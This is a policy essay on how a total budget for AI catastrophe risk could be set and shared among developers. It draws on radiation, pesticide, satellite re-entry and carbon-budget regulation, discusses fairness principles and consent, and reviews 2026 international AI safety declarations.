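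This history is discouraging for an AI risk budget. The scheme failed partly because its probabilities were poor, but also because missions during the 1970s found Mars and the outer planets more hostile to life than scientists had expected, which made strict protection seem less necessary. AI models, by contrast, are becoming more capable, so regulators have less reason to relax protections.

### Radiation protection

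Radiation regulators limit the dose that each person receives, then set lower limits for each source. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends the figures, and national governments make them law. Members of the public may receive up to 1 millisievert (a unit of dose weighted for biological harm) a year from all regulated sources, including the dose they will receive in later years from radioactive material they swallow or inhale that year. By the commission's estimates, a year at this limit adds roughly a one in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer.

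No single source may use the whole allowance. The UK, for example, applies a constraint of 0.3 millisieverts a year to a new source of radioactive discharges. Someone living near three such sources could receive at most 0.9 millisieverts from them, which leaves 0.1 of the 1 millisievert allowance for anything else. A fourth source at the constraint would raise the dose to 1.2 millisieverts, so a regulator would have to tighten the constraints or refuse permission. Operators must also keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the constraint.

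The scheme works partly because few people live near several large sources. A country can build more nuclear plants in different places without bringing any one person closer to the limit. Spreading out AI developers would not help in the same way, because a model that starts a pandemic or disables power grids could threaten people everywhere. If each developer were allowed 30% of the total risk, four developers could together exceed it.

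The limit also excludes the largest sources of radiation. Natural radiation gives the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year, and patients may receive much more from medical treatment. Regulators exclude natural radiation because they can do little about most of it, and medical doses because the patient receives the benefit. An AI budget could likewise exclude risks that existed before modern AI. It would make less sense to exclude models because they are useful, since people who never use a model would still share the risk of a catastrophe.

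### Pesticides and drinking water

In 1996 the US Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider all of a person's exposures to a pesticide together, including those from food, drinking water and use around the home. The EPA described the acceptable total as a "risk cup". Each approved use adds to the cup, and once the cup is full, the agency can't approve another use unless it removes or restricts an existing one.

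The EPA applied this approach to chlorpyrifos, an insecticide widely used on farms and in homes. In 2000 the manufacturers agreed to end nearly all household uses and some farm uses. The limit was on combined exposure, so ending these uses let them keep many of the others.

Congress also told the agency to consider the combined effects of chemicals that harm the body in the same way. The organophosphates, a family of insecticides that attack the nervous system, therefore share one risk allowance, so a manufacturer can't gain a new allowance by selling a closely related chemical under a new name. AI models with the same flaw could share an allowance for the same reason. But pesticides that act in different ways have separate allowances, so no limit covers the risk from all pesticides together.

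The law also requires a reserve for uncertainty. The EPA must apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe.

For contaminants in drinking water, the agency often allots a fixed share of the acceptable dose to water. It usually defaults to 20% when it lacks good data on other routes of exposure, and it can go up to 80% with better evidence. Suppose the acceptable dose of a chemical is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, or 0.7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. If water gets 20% of that and the adult drinks two litres a day, the limit is 0.07 milligrams per litre. The remaining 80% is for food, air and other routes.

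Allotting 20% of the allowable exposure to drinking water lets the EPA set a limit for water without measuring every other source, but the 20% is a precaution rather than an estimate. It may be needlessly strict if water is the only important source, or too generous if food already supplies more than the other 80%. An AI regulator could similarly reserve a share of the risk budget for stolen or internal models and change it as evidence arrived.

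Pesticide limits also have an advantage over an AI budget, because toxicologists can give animals different doses and look for the level at which harm begins. For most effects other than cancer, the EPA assumes that a low enough dose is safe, so the risk cup measures a dose rather than the probability of disaster.

### Satellite re-entry

US rules generally limit the casualty risk from one satellite's re-entry to one in 10,000, measured as the expected number of people on the ground whom falling debris will injure or kill. This was a reasonable safeguard when large objects came down occasionally, but it doesn't cap the total risk when companies launch thousands of satellites.

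The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Large Constellations of Satellites* (2022) that almost 5,500 active satellites were in orbit that spring, and cited an estimate that operators would launch another 58,000 by 2030. If 58,000 satellites each lasted five years, about 11,600 would re-enter every year. If each posed the maximum risk the rule allows, debris would be expected to injure or kill about 1.2 people a year.

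The FAA examined the problem for Congress in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). According to a passage quoted in ClickOrlando's *FAA warning falling SpaceX satellites will soon pose fatal risk for earthlings* (2023), an estimated 28,000 hazardous fragments would reach the ground each year by 2035 if constellations grew as expected and debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry. The fragments would injure or kill an average of 0.6 people a year.

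SpaceX rejected the analysis as "preposterous, unjustified and inaccurate" and said it designs its satellites to burn up completely. The Week's *Yes, satellites could fall from the sky* reports that the Aerospace Corporation, which helped produce the study, assumed each SpaceX satellite could drop three 300-gram pieces. If every satellite in the estimate did so, the FAA's figures would imply a casualty risk of about 0.6 in 10,000 per satellite, so each one would pass the test even on the estimate SpaceX considers far too high.

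Regulators have been slow to limit the total risk. Ailor (2020) noted that safety limits for test ranges offered some guidance on acceptable yearly risk, but that nobody had discussed a yearly limit for large constellations. Under the US government's debris guidelines, revised in 2019, its programmes should limit the cumulative casualty risk from a large constellation, but the guidelines set no numerical limit. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio, now requires applicants to state a numerical casualty risk, according to the FAA's technical study *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations*. A regulator could at least use those figures to add up the risks.

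Pardini and Anselmo (2026) found that the risk from uncontrolled re-entries between 2010 and 2024 was still very low but rising quickly, both for individual objects and for all of them together. Operators can reduce it by designing satellites to burn up or by steering them into empty ocean. The delay in adding up these risks has been tolerable because one piece of debris is unlikely to hurt more than a few people. A regulator equally slow to add up AI risks might find out too late that the total was unacceptable.

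### Applying these methods to AI

The table applies a simplified version of each method to the running example, in which the budget is 0.1% over ten years. The last two columns show the total risk if everyone uses their full allowance, first with five developers making 200 releases and then with ten making 400.

| Method | Limit, in a million | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
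| Aviation: divide the total by an assumed number of sources | 5 per release | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Planetary protection: reserve 12% for all newcomers together | 176 per existing developer | 0.088% | 0.1% |
| Radiation: cap each source at 30% of the total | 300 per developer | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| Pesticides: approve uses until the cup is full | None fixed in advance | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Re-entry: allow each event one in 10,000 | 100 per release | 2.0% | 3.9% |

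Only the planetary protection and pesticide methods keep the total at 0.1% when the number of developers doubles, and both put latecomers at a disadvantage. Under COSPAR's planetary protection method, five new developers would each get 24 in a million, about a seventh of what each existing developer has. Under the pesticide risk cup, they might get nothing until another developer gave up a use.

The aviation, radiation and pesticide schemes have lasted under regulators who can refuse or withdraw permission. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and the EPA can cancel a pesticide's approval. No body has comparable power over frontier AI developers in every country, and no regulator can recall an open-weight model. COSPAR's position was closer to that of an AI regulator today, because two rival powers held most of the spaceflight capability and COSPAR could only make recommendations.

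These three regulators can also measure things such as how often a part fails, how much radiation a person receives or how much pesticide is left on an apple. They can see many small failures and correct their rules before a large one. AI developers can measure capabilities and count near misses, but their risk estimates are dominated by the chance that a dangerous capability leads to mass death, which nobody can measure reliably. COSPAR's estimates had the same problem with microbial growth.

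AI has one advantage over pesticides and aircraft parts because only a few companies and state bodies build the most capable models. A regulator could count these developers and see when a new one appeared. It could also follow COSPAR's later practice and enforce limits on things outsiders can check, such as test results and the strength of safeguards. But COSPAR stopped adding up risk across missions when it adopted that practice. An AI regulator would need to keep a total, even a rough one, and tighten the limits for each model whenever the number of developers or releases exceeded the forecast.

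## The carbon budget as a model

Climate policy already uses a running total of this kind, called a carbon budget. It is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below a chosen level of warming. Unlike COSPAR's total for contaminating Mars, it limits something people can measure, and scientists recalculate it every year.

### From degrees to tonnes

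The budget works because warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 people have ever emitted. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the land and oceans absorb a smaller share as emissions mount, and the two effects roughly cancel. CO2 stays in the air so long that the year of emission hardly affects the warming it causes.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, use a central estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. To work out the budget for 1.5°C, they start from human-caused warming of 1.24°C, the average for 2016 to 2025, and set aside 0.10°C for future warming from other pollutants. That leaves 0.16°C for CO2:

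0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

This budget is counted from the middle of that decade. Between then and the end of 2025, people emitted about 213 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and thawing permafrost and similar effects use up about 7 billion tonnes more of the budget. That leaves roughly 140 billion tonnes, close to the published figure of 130 billion.

The table gives the budgets from the start of 2026 in billions of tonnes, and how long each would last at the 2025 emissions rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year.

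| Warming limit | 50% chance of staying below | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 (3 years) | 80 (2 years) | 30 (under a year) |
| 1.7°C | 500 (12 years) | 390 (9 years) | 300 (7 years) |
| 2°C | 1,050 (25 years) | 860 (20 years) | 690 (16 years) |

These percentages cover only the uncertainty about how strongly CO2 warms the planet. Forster and colleagues estimate that a budget could be larger or smaller by about 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the central budget for 1.5°C, depending on how far the world cuts methane and other pollutants.

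The newest estimate, in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (November 2026), puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026. This is higher than Forster and colleagues' earlier estimate of 130 billion because the two groups use different methods, not because the budget has grown. For January 2026, the Global Carbon Project had estimated 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C, so the groups differed by about a year of emissions for 1.5°C and hardly at all for 2°C. On Forster and colleagues' figures, emissions during 2026 leave less than 90 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and nothing for an 83% chance.

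### One number, and pledges that don't add up to it

The carbon budget turned a temperature goal into a single number that anyone can track. The budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C fell from 500 billion tonnes of CO2 at the start of 2020 to 130 billion at the start of 2026, according to the summary sheet *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026).

A carbon budget also lets governments test a national target against the global goal. Suppose a country emits 1% of the world's CO2 and claims 1% of the remaining budget for a 67% chance at 2°C. Its share is 8.6 billion tonnes, which would last about 20 years at its current rate, or about 40 if it cut emissions in a straight line to zero. Countries may dispute whether 1% is a fair share, but a target of reaching zero in a straight line over 60 years would exceed it.

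Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, and no rule requires the targets to add up to the carbon budget. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) covers the UN Environment Programme's annual comparison of pledges with what the temperature goal requires. It reports that limiting the overshoot of 1.5°C to the smallest still possible would require the world to cut emissions by 45% by 2035. Current pledges, if kept in full, would cut them by 11–15% from 2025 levels. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, and 1.9°C if they keep every pledge they have announced.

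Emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7% a year in the decade before last to 0.3% in the past decade. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown is due to the carbon budget, because solar power, wind power and electric vehicles have also spread quickly.

Frontier AI developers are in a similar position to these governments, because each writes its own safety framework. Outsiders can add up the climate pledges and publish the shortfall, but they can't do this for the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, since none combined a severity of harm with a probability.

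### Measuring emissions and estimating risk

Estimates of carbon emissions are uncertain, and even those for past years get revised. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty at ±8% for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, but ±70% for CO2 from changes in land use, such as clearing forests. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) says that the latest Global Carbon Project report raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less CO2 than scientists had thought.

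Still, an uncertainty of 8% is small compared with the uncertainty in AI risk, where two careful analysts could differ by a factor of ten or more. Climate scientists can also check their accounts against the atmosphere, which collects everyone's CO2 whether or not they report it. According to Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, 48% of emissions over the past decade stayed in the air, land took up 22% and the oceans 27%, which leaves 3% unexplained. There is no similar way to measure the combined risk from five AI developers, so if all five underestimated their risk by a factor of ten, their accounts would still balance.

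### Tonnes add up and models interact

A tonne of CO2 from a German steelworks warms the planet as much as one from a car in Delhi, which is why governments can let companies trade permits to emit. But two AI models that cost the same to train can pose very different risks. One might be a coding assistant and the other a model that can design viruses.

In principle, probability removes this difficulty by giving different risks a common unit, as the tonne does for carbon emissions. If one model has a one in a million chance of killing a million people in a cyberattack and another has the same chance of doing so through a pandemic, the two use equal amounts of the society's budget. However, people can't measure these probabilities as they can measure tonnes of carbon.

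A model's risk depends on which other models exist, because models can share flaws or be more dangerous in combination. A rival's release could therefore change a developer's entry in a risk account. A country's entry in a carbon account doesn't change this way, since an extra billion tonnes of CO2 causes nearly the same warming whoever else is emitting.

Climate change has interactions too. Some air pollution cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, so cleaning it up exposes warming that the pollution had hidden. Forster and colleagues' updated models show a larger effect, which reduced the remaining budget by about 100 billion tonnes. Scientists can subtract this effect because they can estimate its size, but nobody has an estimate of that quality for interactions between AI models.

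### Degrees of harm

Carbon damage increases gradually. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's finding that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. If warming passes 1.5°C, countries can still try to keep it below 1.6°C, and UNEP now describes the task as keeping the overshoot small and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

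The risk of an AI catastrophe can also rise gradually. A society that exceeds its 0.1% budget by half has a 0.15% chance of catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to stop counting then, because 0.2% would be worse. But the effects of carbon emissions are easier to see. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, and the number of days with marine heatwaves has more than tripled since 1991. A society that took on five times its budgeted AI risk would still have a 99.5% chance of reaching the end of the decade without a catastrophe, and its leaders might conclude that the budget had been too strict.

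### Could defensive AI count as removal?

People can remove carbon from the air after emitting it. In a September 2026 report summarised in WRI's *Statement* (2026), UNEP found that the world could still bring temperatures down after passing 1.5°C by cutting emissions deeply and eventually removing more CO2 than it emits. Forster and colleagues write that removing a tonne of CO2 probably reverses the warming from emitting a tonne if the overshoot is small, but that in some models this holds less well for larger amounts.

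Carbon removal is also far easier to promise than to do. The Global Carbon Project estimates that newer methods, not counting forest planting, offset about 2 million of the 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that fossil fuels emit in a year, or less than 30 minutes' worth.

The closest AI equivalent to carbon removal would be a defence, such as using AI to repair software flaws, that reduces the committed risk of public models without recalling any copies. Such a defence can reduce only future risk. Some of the CO2 emitted in 1990 is still in the air, but a model that its developer withdrew and deleted last year poses no remaining risk to reduce.

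Each defence also addresses only particular risks, whereas a machine that captures CO2 can offset a tonne from any source. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control. Adding up the credits for separate defences can also overstate how much they reduce risk. Suppose 200 public models together carry a 400 in a million risk of causing a pandemic, and two unrelated defences would each halve it. Each defence alone would remove 200 in a million, so two developers could claim credits that cancel the entire risk. But with both defences in place, a risk of 100 in a million would remain.

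Carbon accounting shows the risk of giving credit for things that would have happened anyway. National greenhouse gas inventories for 2023 came to 10.6 billion tonnes less than the scientific estimate, mainly because governments count extra plant growth on land they manage as a removal, even when additional CO2 in the air caused it. The scientific estimate treats that growth as natural. An AI developer could similarly claim credit for vaccines or security fixes that others were already going to produce.

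A regulator could reasonably lower its estimate of total risk when defences improve, since the people at risk are safer. Letting a particular developer create more risk in return needs much stronger evidence. The developer would have to show that it caused the improvement, that no one else has claimed it, and that the defence will last as long as the danger it offsets. A defence that stops today's models may fail against next year's, just as a forest used to offset emissions releases its carbon if it burns.

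### Looking for a substitute for the tonne

If risk is too hard to measure, a regulator might ration something measurable that tends to rise with it. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the candidate most like a tonne of emissions because it is a physical quantity that can be added across companies. In the running example, dividing the budget equally allowed a risk of 0.5 in a million for every 10^26 operations.

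The figure for compute is only the budget divided by a forecast, and the real risk could be a hundred times higher or lower. Climate scientists estimated their similar figure, 0.45°C, from evidence about the climate.

Compute also lacks the proportionality to harm that makes the carbon budget work. Ten training runs of 10^27 operations use as much compute as one run of 10^28, but the large run may produce a model that can do things none of the smaller ones can. Better algorithms also change the risk per operation. Suppose that after two years, with 0.08% of the risk budget left, the regulator finds that each operation has become three times as dangerous. The compute the industry may still use falls from 1.6 × 10^29 operations to about 5 × 10^28. A fixed compute allowance would not account for this change, and revising it would require the risk estimate that compute was supposed to replace.

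Capability levels track the danger more closely, but they can't be added together, since two models at level three are not equivalent to one at level six. A regulator could get round this by assigning points to each level, much as climate accountants convert methane into an equivalent amount of CO2. The decade's budget might be 1,000 points, each representing a risk of one in a million. A closed model might use 1 point at a moderate level of capability and 10 at a high level, and publishing the weights might multiply either figure by ten. An open-weight model at the high level would then use 100 points, a tenth of the budget.

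Outsiders could check most of that arithmetic, and the charges would reflect differences that compute doesn't measure. But the charges would still be judgements, and if every one were ten times too low, the industry could stay within its 1,000 points and still create a risk of about 1%. Developers would also gain little from better safeguards unless the regulator lowered their charges in return. Points seem better than compute for dividing the budget, but compute is more useful for finding large training runs that a developer has not declared.

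### What an AI regulator could borrow

The part of the carbon budget model that is easiest to apply to AI may be the annual comparison of countries' pledges with the total budget. UNEP publishes this comparison in its Emissions Gap Report, although it has no power over any country. An independent body could do the same for AI if developers stated how much risk they were prepared to create.

Such a body should report new risk separately from changes in its estimates. The carbon budget for 1.5°C fell by 370 billion tonnes between the starts of 2020 and 2026, but emissions accounted for only about 250 billion of that. Most of the rest came from revised science. In the latest update, the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes even though people had emitted about 42 billion in 2025. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that human-caused warming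 had risen less than expected. The headline figure alone would have hidden that year's emissions. AI risk estimates will change much more than this, and developers will want to treat every downward revision as room for another release.

Climate policy also shows the problem with letting emitters set their own shares of a budget. Governments agreed on temperature limits in Paris but let each country choose its own contribution, so when the budget for 1.5°C ran low, no country had exceeded its share because no shares had been agreed. An AI risk budget would have the same weakness unless the total were divided into shares from the start.

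## Who should get what share of the budget

Governments have argued for decades about national shares of the carbon budget, and most of the principles they proposed could also apply to an AI risk budget. Each principle favours different developers or countries.

### Six ways to divide the total

The simplest rule is to give every developer an equal share. In the running example, each of the five developers could create a risk of 200 in a million over the decade. The regulator would only have to count developers, and no company would have to show that it deserved more than another. But it is odd to treat companies equally, just as it is with countries. If governments had split the carbon budget evenly among countries, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have received as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Equal shares would give a developer with a billion users the same allowance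 as one with a thousand, and two companies that merged would lose half their combined allowance.

Large emitters tend to prefer shares based on current size. When the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, governments gave existing polluters most of their permits free, based largely on past emissions. This made the scheme easier to start, because the companies with the most to lose were the best placed to block it. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* gives a similar example from the Cold War. When missile talks began, the Soviet Union was slightly behind, and a freeze that preserved a small American lead was better for it than a race it might lose badly. A Chinese AI developer might accept a slowdown for the same reason. This account simplifies the history, since the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States by the time they signed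 the freeze in 1972.

Basing shares on current size rewards whoever did most to cause the problem. European power companies that received free carbon permits raised their prices as if they had paid for them, and kept the extra revenue. An AI regulator that based shares on current risk would give the largest allowance to the most dangerous developer, and developers who expected the scheme would have a reason to take more risk before it began. The regulator could remove that incentive by using figures from before anyone proposed the scheme, but the developer that was riskiest then would still get the most.

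The philosopher Peter Singer and others have argued for dividing emissions by population, because nobody has a better claim to the atmosphere than anybody else. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and emits about an eighth of its CO2, so it would have to cut deeply or pay others for part of their share. Suppose AI risk were divided the same way, and three of the five developers were American and two Chinese. The American companies would share a risk of about 40 in a million and the Chinese ones about 170. The other 790 would belong to countries without a frontier developer, which could sell their shares or make everyone safer by leaving them unused. Dividing by population reflects who bears the risk better than any other division, but it is also the one that the American and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, would be least likely to accept.

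Another approach is to favour the developers whose models do the most good for each unit of risk. The philosopher Henry Shue drew a similar distinction in climate policy between the emissions that poor people need to survive and those that come from luxuries. A model that helps discover drugs might therefore take priority over one that writes advertisements. Benefits would affect how the budget is divided, but not its total size. However, benefits are hard to measure, and developers are likely to exaggerate them. Revenue is easier to measure, but using it would give most weight to what rich customers want.

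A regulator could also give smaller shares to developers that can reduce their risk cheaply, and larger ones to those for which safeguards are expensive. The industry would then spend less to reach the same level of safety. But the rule can penalise competence with a smaller share, because a developer that has spent years learning to build safeguards may be able to add the next one cheaply. Developers also know their own costs better than the regulator does, so each has a reason to exaggerate them.

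In climate talks, poorer countries argue that they should have priority for what is left of the carbon budget because rich countries used most of it while industrialising. Countries without frontier AI have a similar complaint. A note co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that they will have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Small states also have little influence over the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

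The comparison with industrialisation is imperfect because a country could not industrialise using another's coal-fired power stations, but its hospitals can use an American or Chinese model. It may need guaranteed access to AI rather than permission to create risk, although a foreign government could withdraw that access in a dispute. The note proposes that mid-sized economies develop advanced AI together. Several latecomers could then share one allowance, which would use less of the budget than separate ones.

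### Where to cut risk, and who should pay

Cutting risk where it is cheapest achieves a given level of total risk for the least money. Suppose one developer spent $6 million removing its last unit of risk, where a unit is a one in a million chance of catastrophe over the decade, and another could remove one more unit for $2 million. If the first had left its unit in place and the second had removed one instead, total risk would be the same and the industry would have saved $4 million. Such swaps keep saving money until the last unit costs every developer the same.

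In symbols, developer i removes aᵢ units at a cost of Cᵢ(aᵢ). The regulator wants to minimise the sum of these costs while making the aᵢ add up to the required cut. Calculus gives the condition

C₁′(a₁) = C₂′(a₂) = … = C₅′(a₅) = λ

where C′ is the marginal cost, or the cost of removing one more unit, and λ is what it would cost the industry to tighten the budget by one unit. The result assumes that each further unit costs a developer more than the last. A developer whose first unit would cost more than λ should make no cut. The result also assumes that a unit removed at one company makes up for a unit kept at another, which may be false if their models share flaws or are more dangerous in combination.

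Suppose the five developers differ. Without further safeguards, they would create a combined risk of 2,000 units, twice the budget. The cost of removing one more unit rises by $10,000 for every unit already removed at developer B, by $20,000 at A and C, and by $40,000 at D and E. The table compares three ways to set their limits, which are given in chances per million over the decade. It uses current risk as the measure of current size, as the EU used past emissions.

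| Developer | Risk without further safeguards | Limit with equal shares | Limit by current size | Limit at least total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 200 | 350 | 500 |
| B | 500 | 200 | 250 | 100 |
| C | 300 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| D | 300 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| E | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Industry's cost | None | $3.25 billion | $2.41 billion | $2 billion |

Society faces the same 0.1% risk under all three rules, but A's limit varies from 200 to 500. Equal shares are expensive because A has to remove 500 units, the last of which costs $10 million, while E removes none. Under the rule that minimizes total cost, the last unit each developer removes costs $4 million. B spends $800 million on safeguards under this rule, twice as much as A, although A started out more dangerous.

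The derivation doesn't require B to bear that expense. Suppose each developer starts with a right to 200 units, and any developer that uses more must pay $4 million per extra unit to those that use fewer. A uses 500 units, so it pays $1.2 billion for the extra 300, split equally between B, C and E. A spends $1.6 billion in total, including its own safeguards. B's net cost falls to $400 million, and E makes a profit of $200 million. If the starting rights are based on current size instead, A spends $1 billion in total and E has to pay $200 million. The risk limits and the industry's total cost of $2 billion are the same either way.

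A regulator can therefore use cost to decide where to cut risk and a principle of fairness to decide who pays. If the rights belonged to the world's population, the developers would have to buy all 1,000 units at $4 million each, for a total of $4 billion, or about 50 cents per person. This assumes that the regulator knows how much risk each developer causes, which is hard to work out when it takes several of them to produce a harm.

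### Consent

Some critics deny that developers are entitled to any share. They argue that a company may not gamble with strangers' lives for profit, even though people may gamble with their own, and that dividing up the permission fairly does not make it legitimate. Ekō's campaign page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) accuses AI companies of "treating the entire world as a laboratory". The declaration would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", according to the text on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. That amounts to a budget of zero for superintelligence until both conditions hold.

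Taken literally, a rule against imposing risk without consent would also ban driving, because pedestrians never agreed to the danger from passing cars. One common reply is that such risks are part of a fair exchange, since nearly everyone benefits from road transport and nearly everyone is exposed to its dangers. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because a few companies create the risk and many of the people exposed to it may gain little.

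How much this matters depends on the size of the harm. If a catastrophe killed one million of the world's roughly eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of it would add about one in eight million to the average person's risk of death over the decade. Road accidents kill about one person in 700 over the same period. But if the catastrophe were human extinction, the added risk would be one in 1,000 for everyone. A society that accepted the smaller risk on its members' behalf would need a much stronger mandate to accept the larger one.

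If a scheme needed everybody's agreement, one person could veto it. Decisions by elected governments are a more realistic substitute, but they only work for people whose governments take part. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at a UN summit in November 2026 that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. allAfrica reports that she also thought a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A switch would give Barbados more control over the AI it buys, but would not protect it from a pandemic that someone started elsewhere with the same model. Barbados would need a say in the size of the total budget to get that protection. The consent objection also suggests that a developer's share should be a permission the public can revoke, rather than property.

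### Giving the whole budget to one project

Dividing the budget among developers may itself be dangerous. In 2023 the researchers Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A single project would have no rivals to race against, and its supervisors would have only one organisation to oversee and one set of weights to protect.

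In the running example, a single project that made four releases a year would make 40 over the decade instead of 200. At 5 in a million each, the total risk would fall from 0.1% to 0.02%. This assumes the project's releases would be no riskier than the ones they replaced. If the project pooled the talent and computing power of all five developers, each release might be a larger and more dangerous advance. The lower risk also depends on a ban that works everywhere else.

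The main reply is that whoever controlled the project might control everyone else. Guterres has described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. A single project would concentrate that power further. The budget in the running example would not cover this danger, because someone could seize power without killing a million people.

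Moving from five developers to one reduces the chance of catastrophe over the decade by 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,250. If it raises the chance of an equally bad dictatorship by more than that, the society is worse off, and it is hard to be confident that the increase would be smaller than that. But if each release carried a 0.1% risk, going from 200 releases to 40 would cut the total risk of catastrophe from 18.1% to 3.9%, which might justify a considerable political risk. A single project therefore makes more sense for a society that is far over its budget than for one that can already keep within it.

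The quality of supervision matters too. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that they are effective only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects lower-paid evaluators to be outmatched or to end up applying for jobs at the companies they monitor. A single project could make supervision worse, because there would be no rival project to compare its safety record with, and if a government ran it, the supervisor would answer to the owner.

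### Who could set the shares

Companies are poorly placed to divide the budget among themselves. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the industry should not shape its own regulation even if its leaders mean well. US antitrust law might also prevent companies from agreeing on how many models each could release, since Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent them from agreeing to a coordinated pause.

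Some in the AI industry want governments to take the lead. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government in a letter to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). But Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how it would work.

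The most specific proposals limit time rather than risk. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Like shares based on current size, a uniform wait tends to preserve the leader's advantage, even though it appears to treat companies equally. It also does not cap total risk, because the wait is the same for dangerous and safe models.

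### The 2026 declarations

Three international or White House initiatives in late 2026 addressed the safety of frontier AI. None set a common limit on risk.

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

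The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor could confirm under it that a company's controls work as intended without asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even if all six companies passed, nobody would have to add up their risks.

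The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That wording excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no maximum probability of harm for a model or for the industry, and assigns no shares of a risk budget.

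Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments include France, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta and xAI are not listed. Two weeks later, President Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Macron has suggested one way to enforce it, by making acceptance of the principles a condition of market access. If enough countries without frontier developers acted together, they could also use access to their markets to demand a say in a risk budget.

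Guterres made the broadest proposal at the summit in Barbados on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The framework would cover safety measures, testing, standards, transparency, independent evaluation and help for countries to put these into practice. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

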